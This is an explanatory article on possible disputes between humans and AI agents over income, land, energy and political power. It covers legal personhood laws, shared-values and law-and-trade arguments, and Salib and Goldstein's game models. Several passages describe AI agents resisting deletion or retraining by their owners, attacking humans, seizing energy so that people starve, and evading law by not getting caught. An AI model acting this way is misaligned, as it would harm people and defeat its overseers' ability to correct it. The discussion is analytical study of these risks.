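# Distributive conflict between humans and AI agents in the economy

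## What humans and AI agents could dispute, and who owns what today

Distributive conflict between humans and AI agents is a possible future dispute over who gets the output, income, land and energy of an economy in which AI systems do much of the work. Suppose an AI agent earns income by running a bookkeeping service, and the government taxes that income to pay the rent of a man who can no longer find bookkeeping work. Then a plot of land comes up for sale. The agent wants it for a server hall, where more copies of itself could run, and the man wants it for a home. They now have opposed interests in both the tax rate and the plot, even if neither is malicious or mistaken.

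An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little direct supervision, and that may earn, spend or compete for resources as it does so. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI, give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Such an agent has to buy, sell and make deals. It "wants" something if it acts fairly consistently to get it, whether or not it has feelings. It is unsettled whether today's systems have wants even in this limited sense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximizing a consistent set of preferences, but also cite later researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable.

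The parties to a distributive conflict may pursue it by bargaining, politics, law or force, so it differs from a violent takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. A distributive conflict could end in a takeover, but it could also continue for decades in tax courts and before zoning boards. An AI system could also attempt a takeover for reasons unrelated to distribution.

This conflict is harder to separate from disputes among humans over who owns the machines. If the bookkeeping agent only carries out its owner's wish for a server hall, then the man is in an old kind of property dispute with the owner. The agent becomes a party in its own right only to the extent that its goals differ from the owner's. Alignment aims to close that gap by making an AI system want, or reliably do, what its developers or users intend. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to an incomplete contract.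 A designer cannot write down everything that matters, so even a system that is clearly optimizing may be optimizing something the designer never intended. Still, nearly every observable economic dispute about AI in 2026 is between humans.

If the man and the agent had shared values, meaning that they wanted the same kinds of things, they could still be in conflict, depending on what they wanted. An impartial preference is about how the world goes and does not favor its holder, such as "whoever needs the plot most should get it." Two parties who hold that preference and agree on the facts will agree on who should get the plot. A self-regarding preference is for one's own share, such as "I should have the house." Two parties can hold that preference in identical words and be rivals because each wants the house for itself.

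### Four sources of dispute

**Unpaid work.** Owners keep what their agents earn. A person whose earnings all went to someone else would probably develop a grievance, meaning a belief that one's share or treatment is unfair, strong enough to affect what one does. (For current AI systems, the word refers only to their statements and behavior.) Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent's reward function, the score that its training pushes it to raise, so that the agent has no urge to shirk. This is a reason to doubt that agents would develop the same grievance. But an agent that does not mind the work might still object to earning nothing, because it wants what the wages would buy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue its goals,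 whatever they are, since an AI system cannot run without computing power.

**Taxes on what agents produce.** The man's rent money is a transfer, meaning income or goods given to someone who supplies no work or capital in return, usually paid for by taxes. If the government gave him an apartment or free electricity, that would be in-kind support, a transfer of a specific good instead of cash. In either case, the bookkeeping business can't spend the taxed money on servers. If he instead owned shares in the business and lived on the dividends, he would be a rentier, someone who lives on income from property and supplies no labor. The same money would leave the business as dividends instead of taxes, but his income would be more secure. A new majority in the legislature can quickly cut a transfer, while canceling his shares without paying for them would be expropriation, the taking of property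 by force or by law without adequate compensation. Agents and their owners could also face expropriation if voters decided to take the servers.

**Competition for scarce factors.** A scarce factor is an input whose supply cannot readily be increased, above all land and, for a time, energy. A firm can, by contrast, copy an AI agent at little cost, and every copy that earns money is another potential bidder for the same land and power. Humans are already arguing over land for data centers. Oplinger (2026), in *Monitoring the Ohio Lame-Duck Session*, relays a statehouse reporter's account of an early draft bill that would let utilities take private property for them. The account is secondhand, the draft is unnumbered, and the people on both sides of the dispute are human.

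**Control of the state.** Whoever writes the law sets taxes and zoning and decides who may own property, so a party that controlled the state could settle the other three disputes on its own terms. Humans hold all of that power now. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary, describes how they could lose it if AI systems had the vote, because a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters by copying. It also warns that an AI system with property rights might accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, though it acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful system might do so without any legal status.

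### Who depends on whom

In 2026, AI agents depend on humans far more than humans depend on them. An agent needs chips and electricity to run, somebody to pay for both, and a person or firm with the legal standing to sign whatever it has agreed to. Without that signatory, it can still run but cannot make a binding deal.

Hadfield and Koh point out that legal standing had to be built. People tend to overlook it because they acquire it at birth. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract, and citizenship required registration in the father's village unit. Modern American firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no such system of identity and registration. Arbel and colleagues think that building one will be unusually hard because AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split, merge and vanish. A month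 after signing a lease with the bookkeeping agent, a landlord might not be able to say which of forty running copies had signed it.

Humans could do without AI agents today, though they would lose some profit and convenience. That would change if agents came to do most productive work. People without wages would then depend on the agents' output, while agents that could maintain their own chips and power supply would need people less.

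The later balance would also depend on how many owners there were. Hadfield and Koh expect some pressure toward concentration, because agents generate data as they work and a firm can use that data to improve all its agents at once, so its costs fall as it grows. They also describe a model Koh built with two other economists, in which cheaper coordination abruptly shifts an economy from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. These arguments are theoretical, but if they are roughly right, people without wages would depend on a handful of companies, and the dispute among humans would be severe well before any agent wanted anything for itself.

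### The legal position in late 2026

Legal personhood is the ability to bear legal rights and duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains that corporations have a version of it, in that they own property, sign contracts and are liable for harms, but do not vote. For distribution, the most important part of legal personhood is economic rights, which are the legal power to own property, make contracts and sue.

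No AI system has economic rights under current US law, according to AI Frontiers, and no other country appears to grant them. Four US states have barred AI legal personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

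These laws change little for now, since AI systems did not have legal personhood before. Their main effect is to stop judges from extending it case by case, as they might otherwise have done in a common-law system. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) interprets the Idaho and Utah statutes as also binding agencies and lawmakers, and traces them to a backlash against legal rights for animals and nature. AI was almost an afterthought in Idaho's bill, which predates ChatGPT. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law in court on separation-of-powers grounds. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

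Elsewhere such bills have been popular but slow to pass. Legislators have introduced bills of this kind in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the state Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky representative announced another in September, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). In Ohio, the chair of the House technology committee, who is sponsoring a similar bill, said that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*).

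AI Frontiers points out that the four laws in force leave a large gap because they do not address whether an AI system, which is not a legal person, can run a corporation, which is one. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from holding corporate office, and existing company law fills part of the gap in some places. Arbel and colleagues note, for example, that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal there to create a new kind of legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits, in a trial scheme supervised by regulators.

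Argentina has the most ambitious plan. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law that would create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In public, he described companies that AI would both own and operate, with human shareholders optional, according to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*. The draft is more modest, since it requires a human administrator to oversee the company and makes the company liable for damage its AI systems cause, according to The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company*. The bill had not become law by early July.

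The bill is less strict about owners than about administrators. According to Inc. Russia, it does not require human shareholders. Having a human administrator does not settle who would be entitled to the profits of a company without human shareholders, and for distribution that question matters more than who manages the company.

### Whose money agents spend

Agents already do fairly long paid tasks. At the start of 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited a commercial model, Kimi K2.5, that could direct up to 100 sub-agents, and systems that completed software tasks that take human experts nearly five hours. Newer models have since completed longer tasks. These figures measure what agents can do, not how much of the economy's work they perform. Whatever that share is, the earnings belong to people and firms.

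Agents do not own the money they spend either. It comes from an owner's account, a company's account or a digital wallet, and since an AI system cannot own property, the balance belongs to someone else. This is less obvious with a wallet, because an agent that holds the key can move the money without having legal title to it.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could deal with agents that transact. The first would register every agent to an identified human or firm that answers for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and people who give instructions like "go make $1 million" will not foresee much of what the agent does. The second would treat agents as the law treats corporations and let others sue them directly. This would work only if agents had assets in their own name, under their own control and within reach of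 a court. Today, an agent with a wallet key meets at most one of these conditions, control over the assets. Arbel and colleagues propose a hybrid, a company that humans own and AI systems run.

A more radical idea is to give agents their own currency. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes two AI assistants trying to book the same lodging for their users. One gives way in exchange for a payment in the agent currency, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. This is a design proposal, and the assistants in the example pursue only their users' interests. The user with the more capable assistant would still tend to win. The paper cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals.

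Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy." They classify these economies by whether they were designed or emerged unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much they and the human economy affect each other. A separate currency would make an agent economy less permeable, so a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. By default, they expect a vast, unplanned and permeable agent economy, because permeability results from everyone's combined choices and no single actor can set it. They also accept that a fully sealed one would be useless. Agents that traded only with each other could never outbid the man for land, but their servers need land and power, so the agent economy is bound to affect the human one through the markets for those scarce factors.

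There are four competing views of what would happen if AI agents came to have stakes of their own. One is that humans and agents with the same values would have nothing to fight over. Another is that property, contracts and trade can prevent conflict between parties with different values, and most proposals for AI economic rights are based on this view. A more pessimistic view is that humans who no longer contribute to production would eventually lose their share of output, regardless of their legal rights. Finally, some people deny that AI agents should have economic claims at all, which would leave the division of output to humans.

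## The view that shared values would prevent conflict

Some people think that how humans fare alongside powerful AI agents depends mainly on what the agents want. They tend to make two claims. The first is that humans who could no longer earn a living or defend themselves would be safe only if agents cared about them. The second is that humans and agents with the same values would have nothing to fight over. The first claim is much easier to defend.

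### Why people might come to depend on care

A person who feels nothing for his neighbor may still treat him well, either because the neighbor works better that way or because he would make trouble otherwise. A firm pays its bookkeeper because it needs the books, and a government feeds him partly because hungry crowds riot. If agents did bookkeeping and everything else better and more cheaply than people, and also ran the police and the power grid, the bookkeeper's labor would be worth nothing and his anger would threaten nobody. He might still own land, but a selfish agent would gain more by taking the land than by renting it from him. He would still have food and a home only if someone powerful wanted him to have them.

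In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 book on morals, Hume reached a similar conclusion about an imaginary species that was rational but too weak to resist humans or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans ought to treat such creatures gently, but that the creatures could have no property rights against humans. They would keep their possessions only with human permission, and human kindness would be the only check on human power. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. Humans would be in the same position if AI agents became dominant enough.

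The argument also applies when the powerful party is human. A few owners with obedient agents would not need the bookkeeper either, and he would then depend on their goodwill. But the argument assumes that the powerful party has no other reason for restraint. The economist Robin Hanson, who would rely on law rather than values, thinks that agents would have such a reason because they would need property rules among themselves. If he is wrong, it is hard to see what could replace care as a reason for restraint.

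### Why a little care may not be enough

People could survive on a tiny share of the resources that advanced AI systems might control. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so a system that controlled the whole solar system could keep the human world going using almost none of its resources. This suggests that even very slight care for people would be enough for them to survive.

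Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spend a billionth of the universe's resources on it. But the system could interpret that preference in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere. A system that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first, just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites.

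Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between giving a low weight to exactly the right value and giving any weight to a slightly wrong one. Their example of the second is a system with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They do not expect this outcome, but the example shows that a system can share nearly all of our values and still produce a future that almost nobody would choose.

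An agent that cares slightly about people may still give them nothing, depending on how quickly extra spending on its other goals loses value to it. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to people's good and weight 1 − *w* to some other goal, and divides its resources between them. If each doubling of its spending on either goal adds the same amount of satisfaction before weighting, it will spend exactly the fraction *w* on people. If each extra dollar adds the same amount instead, it will spend everything on the goal with the greater weight, so people will get nothing whenever *w* is below one half.

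These arguments are most convincing for a system that can remake the world as it likes. A weaker agent with a slightly odd idea of fairness, arguing over a tax rate alongside many other parties, would mostly behave like an agent with the right idea, because it could not carry out the options on which the two differ. Yudkowsky and Soares list many ways for care to go wrong, but we cannot tell from the list how likely any of them is, and they call their conclusion a "top guess." Their conclusion is still a good reason not to infer from an agent's pleasant behavior today that it would look after people once it no longer had to.

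### When common values leave nothing to fight over

Hume also described a case in which shared values would prevent conflict. He imagined people who were as concerned for everyone else as for themselves. They would not need promises, because each would already want to help, or boundary stones between their fields. Hume thought that families come close to this. He wrote that religious enthusiasts had often tried to hold all goods in common, but went back to separate property when selfishness returned, sometimes in disguise.

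Economists have a more exact version of the idea. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions, possibly based on different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out in *Incentive-Based Decentralization* that members of a team have an automatic incentive to cooperate.

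A profit-sharing rule in Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, shows what common interests require. Let *W* be the payoff of the whole organization, and let each member *i* receive

*U*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*W* + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is a positive number and *b*ᵢ is a fixed salary. One member's share may be a hundred times another's, but anything that raises *W* raises everybody's pay, so all of them rank the possible outcomes in the same order. This changes if each manager is paid from the profits of his own unit. A manager may then gain by sending false information to headquarters, because headquarters uses his reports to decide what his unit gets.

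Let *W* stand for the good of everyone affected, and suppose that the man and the bookkeeping agent both want only to make *W* as large as possible. If a home on the disputed plot would add 8 to *W* and a server hall would add 5, the agent wants the man to have the plot. Each cares who holds the title only because it affects *W*. If they also share their information and draw the same conclusions from it, they have no motive to compete over who gets what.

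This does not make the plot less scarce. If the server hall would add 12, perhaps by running diagnostic software for a hospital, the man must want the agent to have the plot, even if he has to sleep somewhere worse. The condition therefore applies to him as much as to the agent. A perfectly impartial agent could still be in conflict with a man who wants the home for himself, as most people in his position would. Alignment research might change what agents want, but it would not change what the man wants.

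### The same value and one house

A self-regarding value gives a different result. Suppose the man and the agent each want the same house for themselves, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight destroys 40 percent of the house's value, so each expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from fighting. The table compares this with a case in which both hold the impartial preference that the house should go to whoever needs it most, and both know that this is the man.

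| Outcome | Both think "I should have the house": man's payoff | Both think "I should have the house": agent's payoff | Both think "whoever needs it most should have it": payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man gets the house | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent gets the house | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They fight over it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If both have the impartial preference, they both want the man to have the house and have no reason to fight. If both have the self-regarding preference, each would rather fight than give way, since fighting is worth 0.3 to each and giving way is worth nothing. They would still do better to toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each. The bargaining theory of war builds on this observation to explain why opposed interests need not lead to a fight. Their interests are still opposed, however, because they share the same self-regarding values.

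In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argued that people can come into conflict because they want the same thing. He quoted a remark attributed to Francis I of France about his rival, the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan, and they repeatedly went to war over it. Kant was answering philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. He replied that everyone acting on this desire would produce the opposite of harmony, because each person wants his own welfare. People's wishes may happen to be compatible, but nothing ensures that they will be.

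Training agents to want what humans want could therefore make conflict worse. An agent that learned from human behavior to want security, status and a place of its own would compete with humans for the same things.

### Impartial parties who disagree

Even parties with no preference for their own share can come into conflict, most simply because they disagree about the facts. Suppose the man and the agent both want to use the plot for whatever does the most good for everyone. A home is sure to do 5 units of good, while a server hall will do 10 if it lowers the price of medicine and none if it doesn't. The agent thinks the hall has an 80 percent chance of lowering the price, so it expects 8 units from the hall and prefers it. The man thinks the chance is 30 percent, so he expects 3 and prefers the home.

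They could settle this by pooling their evidence if they reasoned from it in the same way. But the man may be unable to follow the agent's reasoning, and a selfish agent would give him the same forecast to get the hall. Shared values help him only if he knows that the agent has them, and experiments on what current models say and do can give only limited evidence of that.

Disagreement about whose welfare counts would be harder to resolve, because further evidence might not help. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel observes that political opponents often disagree about what impartiality requires. They differ over what is good in human life and what kind of equal consideration people owe each other, so their disputes are about more than their interests.

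AI agents would add a high-stakes disagreement about how much their welfare counts. Suppose that the home would add 5 units of welfare to the man's life, and that the hall would run 1,000 agents with 0.1 units each, or 100 in total, if they have welfare at all. An impartial judge who counts a unit of AI welfare as less than a twentieth of a human unit will give the plot to the man, and one who counts it as more will give it to the agents. If the hall could run 10,000 copies, the threshold would fall to one two-hundredth. So as copying became cheaper, smaller and smaller differences in moral weight could decide who gets the land.

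Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argues that even morally perfect people would need a state to settle such disagreements peacefully. They could still disagree about how far a principle extends or how it applies to a case. They might set up voluntary arbitration, but those who ranked some other value above agreement would either refuse to join or ignore a ruling that threatened that value. Kavka also considers how dispositions would spread among such people if newcomers imitated whoever did well. He distinguishes people who compromise, people who refuse to, and "avengers," whom he models on the grudge-holders in Richard Dawkins's account of animal cooperation. He suggests that the refusers or the avengers could come to dominate in the long run.

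A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, replies that morally perfect people would know this about each other, so they could normally resolve blameless disagreements without violence. It allows for bizarre exceptions, such as a supernatural villain who tricks nearly everyone into thinking their neighbors are murderers. The reply is plausible for people who can recognize each other's goodwill. Humans and AI agents would find this hard, at least at first, so Kavka's argument seems stronger for them than for the people he had in mind.

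### Agents loyal to rival humans

The discussion so far has assumed that agents have views of their own. If developers instead succeed in building agents that want what their users want, existing disputes among humans will continue, with agents working for each side.

An agent that served humanity as a whole would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what humanity wants. That is easy on some matters. Nearly everyone opposes mass killing, and people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than theft. Such agreement could support a rule that agents must not let anyone starve. But even voters within a single country disagree about how much to tax data centers.

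The market may also favor loyal agents over impartial ones. Suppose the bookkeeping agent cared equally about everyone. It might notice that a famine-relief charity needed its help more than its owner did, and stop doing the owner's books. The owner would not buy another agent like it. Customers want an agent that puts them first, and if developers sell what customers want, most agents in use will be partial by design.

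### Whether competition would change what agents want

Even if developers build caring AI agents, selfish ones might take over through natural selection. Selection can operate outside biology if agents differ, later agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents seem likely to meet all three conditions because developers adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy the versions that sell.

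Suppose one firm's agents follow the rule "do not break the law," while a rival's follow the rule "do not get caught breaking the law." The rival's agents have every option the first firm's agents have, plus some profitable illegal ones. If they earn more, other firms will copy them. This can happen even if no one wants selfish agents. Selection could also work much faster than it does in animals, because a new generation of software can follow the last within days or less.

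The first of at least three replies is that customers do much of the selecting and will avoid agents that cheat them. This has some force, but customers can select only on what they see, so they also reward agents that merely appear trustworthy. They also have little reason to avoid an agent that treats them well but cheats a third party.

Another reply is that caring about people doesn't have to make an agent less competitive. An agent that wants to help people in the future has as much reason to gain resources now as one that wants to make paperclips, so it can compete just as hard and be generous later. But people without wages need food in the meantime. Suppose a caring agent gives 1 percent of its wealth to people every year, while a selfish rival with the same starting wealth and rate of return reinvests everything. After about 70 years, the caring agent will have half as much wealth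 as the rival. The gap grows slowly by the standards of software, but it keeps growing, and a more generous agent would fall behind faster.

The best reply is that people can change the rules of competition. If every agent had to pay a tax to support humans, the selfish agent in the example would lose its advantage, because both agents would give up the same 1 percent. Laws that punished cheating would narrow the gap between the honest firm and its rival. This reply holds as long as someone can enforce the tax and the laws. But it also means that shared values would need help from institutions to survive, and the view was originally meant to explain what could protect people when institutions no longer did.

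### Caring about people without copying them

Defenders of the view have a good answer to the example of the house. They say that the aim of alignment was always to build agents that care about humans, not to copy human selfishness into machines, and that such an agent would want the man to have the house.

*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) distinguishes two reasons an AI system might try to do what a person wants. It might be trading with the person, as when someone hires a system that cares only about making paperclips, and the system does the job well and spends its wages on paperclips. Or it might share the person's values, in the sense that its utility function, a numerical ranking of possible outcomes, overlaps with theirs. Barnett thinks that people who are pessimistic about AI usually assume that trade between parties as unequal as humans and AI systems will fail,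 so only a near-perfect match of values would be enough. He is more hopeful about trade.

"The same values" can mean two things here. The man's wish is "I should have the house." An agent that copies this wish word for word wants the house for itself, as Francis wanted Milan. An agent that copies the man's ranking of outcomes, which puts his having the house first, wants him to have it. Only the second agent shares the man's values under Barnett's definition, which is about overlapping rankings, but the phrase "humanlike values," used loosely, covers both.

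Commenters on Barnett's essay disagreed about whether trade should count as alignment. One preferred to call the hired paperclip maker a misaligned system that cooperates because doing so serves its own ends. The distinction matters for distribution because if the agent helps the man for wages, he is safe only while he can pay. Another commenter concluded that people with nothing valuable to offer can only hope, or try to ensure, that AI agents really share their values. Barnett answered that societies rarely expropriate retired people or small countries, although both are weak.

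Building an agent that wants people's good might also be easier than giving it a full copy of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers would not have to list and weight every human desire. Developers could in principle build a system whose goal refers to humans and whatever they are trying to do, including what they would try to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is possible but far beyond present methods. They think it matters more in practice that a system lets people correct it when people find they have made a mistake. They expect this willingness to be corrected to be hard to preserve as systems become more capable.

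Even if AI agents shared human values, some distributive questions would remain open. Suppose that the bookkeeping agent wanted only what was good for people, and that the law let it keep its fees. It would give the money away. It might pay the man's rent or, if it doubted its own judgment, donate to a charity run by AI systems that understood human needs better. If millions of agents did the same, the charity could have a budget as large as a government's without being accountable to voters. People would then argue over its priorities much as they argue over a state budget, and some would object to agents holding money at all.

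### What the view needs

The case for care is strong if human labor has become worthless, human resistance has become harmless, and agents have no selfish reason to respect human property, because nothing else would then protect people. The agents would have to care about people's good as people themselves understand it, and keep caring under competition and as they became more capable. They would not have to agree with people about everything. Another of Barnett's commenters suggested treating alignment as a scale, from agents that share all our values, through agents that won't kill anyone, to agents that won't wipe out humanity, and thought the last of these was probably not very difficult to achieve. The man needs agents somewhere between the first two, since agents that refused to kill him might still let him go hungry.

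Shared values would end distributive conflict only if every party with power, including the human owners, gave up any preference for its own share. The parties would also all have to weigh human and AI welfare in the same way and be able to trust one another's account of the facts. Families sometimes come close to meeting these conditions, but they are small and their members usually know each other well.

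## The view that law, property and trade can keep the peace without shared values

Most people live among neighbors whose aims they do not share. A vegetarian and a butcher can live peacefully next door to each other because both accept the same property law and the same courts. The economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to robots in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He argued that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. A retiree needs the locals to respect his savings but not to share his tastes, and he has most reason to expect that respect where the law that protects his savings is also the law the locals use to settle disputes among themselves. Hanson gave the same advice in the title of another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*.

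If Hanson is right, the man and the bookkeeping agent can both go on wanting the plot for themselves. But the agent may one day be much stronger than the man, and it would then need a reason to keep obeying the law. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that agents could gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that agents would need secure property rights among themselves and would weaken those rights if they robbed people.

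### Why rivals usually bargain

Both arguments draw on the bargaining theory of war, which explains why the man and the agent would do better to toss a coin for the house than to fight over it. Salib and Goldstein apply it to a war between humans and AI systems that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 percent from fighting, and they can bargain over the 20 percent that the war would have destroyed.

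This theory explains how peace could hold, but it doesn't show that the resulting shares would be fair. If the AI systems had a 90 percent chance of winning the same war, they could expect 72 percent from it and humans 8 percent. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but the humans' share could be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent. The humans' minimum falls as their chance of winning falls. The man could therefore lose the plot of land, and much else, in a peaceful negotiation.

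Rational rivals may still fight if they cannot verify each other's strength. Suppose each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 56 percent from the war, and no split can give 56 percent to both. They could correct the mistake by revealing their weapons and plans, but doing so might help the enemy. Rivals may also fight because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. A side growing stronger can promise to be content with half, but it will have reason to ask for more later, so the side that is stronger now may prefer to attack while it can still win.

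In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI systems. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do, and they cannot yet read its intentions from its internal workings. Its abilities may also improve suddenly, which would make earlier bargains out of date. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. With Salib, he also advises against giving AI systems broad rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because these rights would make their strength harder to judge or quicker to change.

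### The game under present law

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players. The AI systems they have in mind are too powerful for people to control reliably, but not powerful enough to be sure of winning a war. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40 percent of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist. It also has reason to regard the police and the government as opponents, since they would back the owner.

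Each player can attack or leave the other alone. A human attack means shutting agents down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by agents means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack | 1,000 each | Agents 5,000, humans 0 |
| Agents leave humans alone | Agents 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

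Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressive one. Both players therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than cooperation would. Threatening the agents with punishment would not help, because agents that already expect deletion have nothing more to lose.

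The payoffs are illustrative and assume a large advantage for whoever attacks a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce different games, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. So the model shows how current law could lead to war, but not how likely that is.

A modest reform would forbid owners to delete or reprogram agents but still let them keep the agents at work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that obedient agents would then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The agents would obey because they would get only 1,000 by fighting. But this peace is fragile, because the agents must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the agents alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough for both. The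 peace would also depend on humans remaining harsh. If they became kinder and left the agents alone, the agents could gain 5,000 by attacking.

### What repeated trade changes

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems economic rights, including the right to sue those who harm them. Courts could then enforce small bargains between humans and agents. For example, an agent could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either party could sue if the other did not deliver. These rights could not make a peace treaty reliable, because if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case.

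In a single trade without an enforceable contract, each party gets 3 if both are honest, but a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5. Both expect to be cheated, so they do not trade and get 1 each. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both parties do better by keeping the bargain.

A successful attack yields 5,000 but happens once and ends all trade, whereas a trade yields each party only 3 but can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. If both expect to trade for much longer than that, each does better by keeping the other alive and solvent.

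This depends on how much they care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would in general just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only of fairly patient parties. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only

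3 + 3(1 − *d*) + 3(1 − *d*)² + … = 3/*d*,

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, the parties could discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year. With one trade a week, the limit would be about 3 percent. A busy economy of humans and agents might pass this test easily. An agent that bought very little from humans, who still owned a great deal, might not.

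Trade also keeps the peace only if it has no known end. Suppose everyone knew when humans would stop having anything worth buying. With 1,666 trades left, the remaining trade would be worth 4,998, and agents would do better to attack. Humans who foresaw this would attack first, the agents would try to move before them, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs an open-ended future. Forecasts of when human work will become worthless might therefore make conflict more likely.

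Even if the two sides could keep trading indefinitely, each has to trust the other. A side that expects to be attacked does best by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should choose trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create this trust, since humans who grant agents rights signal that they intend to trade.

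They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are reasonable evidence that trade can reduce hostility between groups, but in these cases both groups had something to sell.

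### How long people would have something to sell

The man could sell his plot to the agent, but only once. He could rent it out for longer, but an agent that seized the plot would have the land without paying rent. An agent that killed him or drove him away, however, would lose his labor. Salib and Goldstein therefore say that their proposal will protect people in the long run only if human labor remains valuable to AI systems.

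Proponents of this view think trade might keep the peace even if AI agents become better than humans at everything. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty has a comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less by doing the task.

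An agent is less short of time than a person, because it can copy itself. It is more likely to be short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, an agent might hire a person to maintain its servers and use its own chips for something more valuable. The worker doesn't need chips to live, so employing him uses few of them. But he does need energy, including for food and heating. If energy is scarce and the agent can do the same work with less of it, hiring him makes no sense. Salib and Goldstein say that agents would then have a strong incentive to take the world's energy and let people starve. The same reasoning applies to land, which people need for homes and food.

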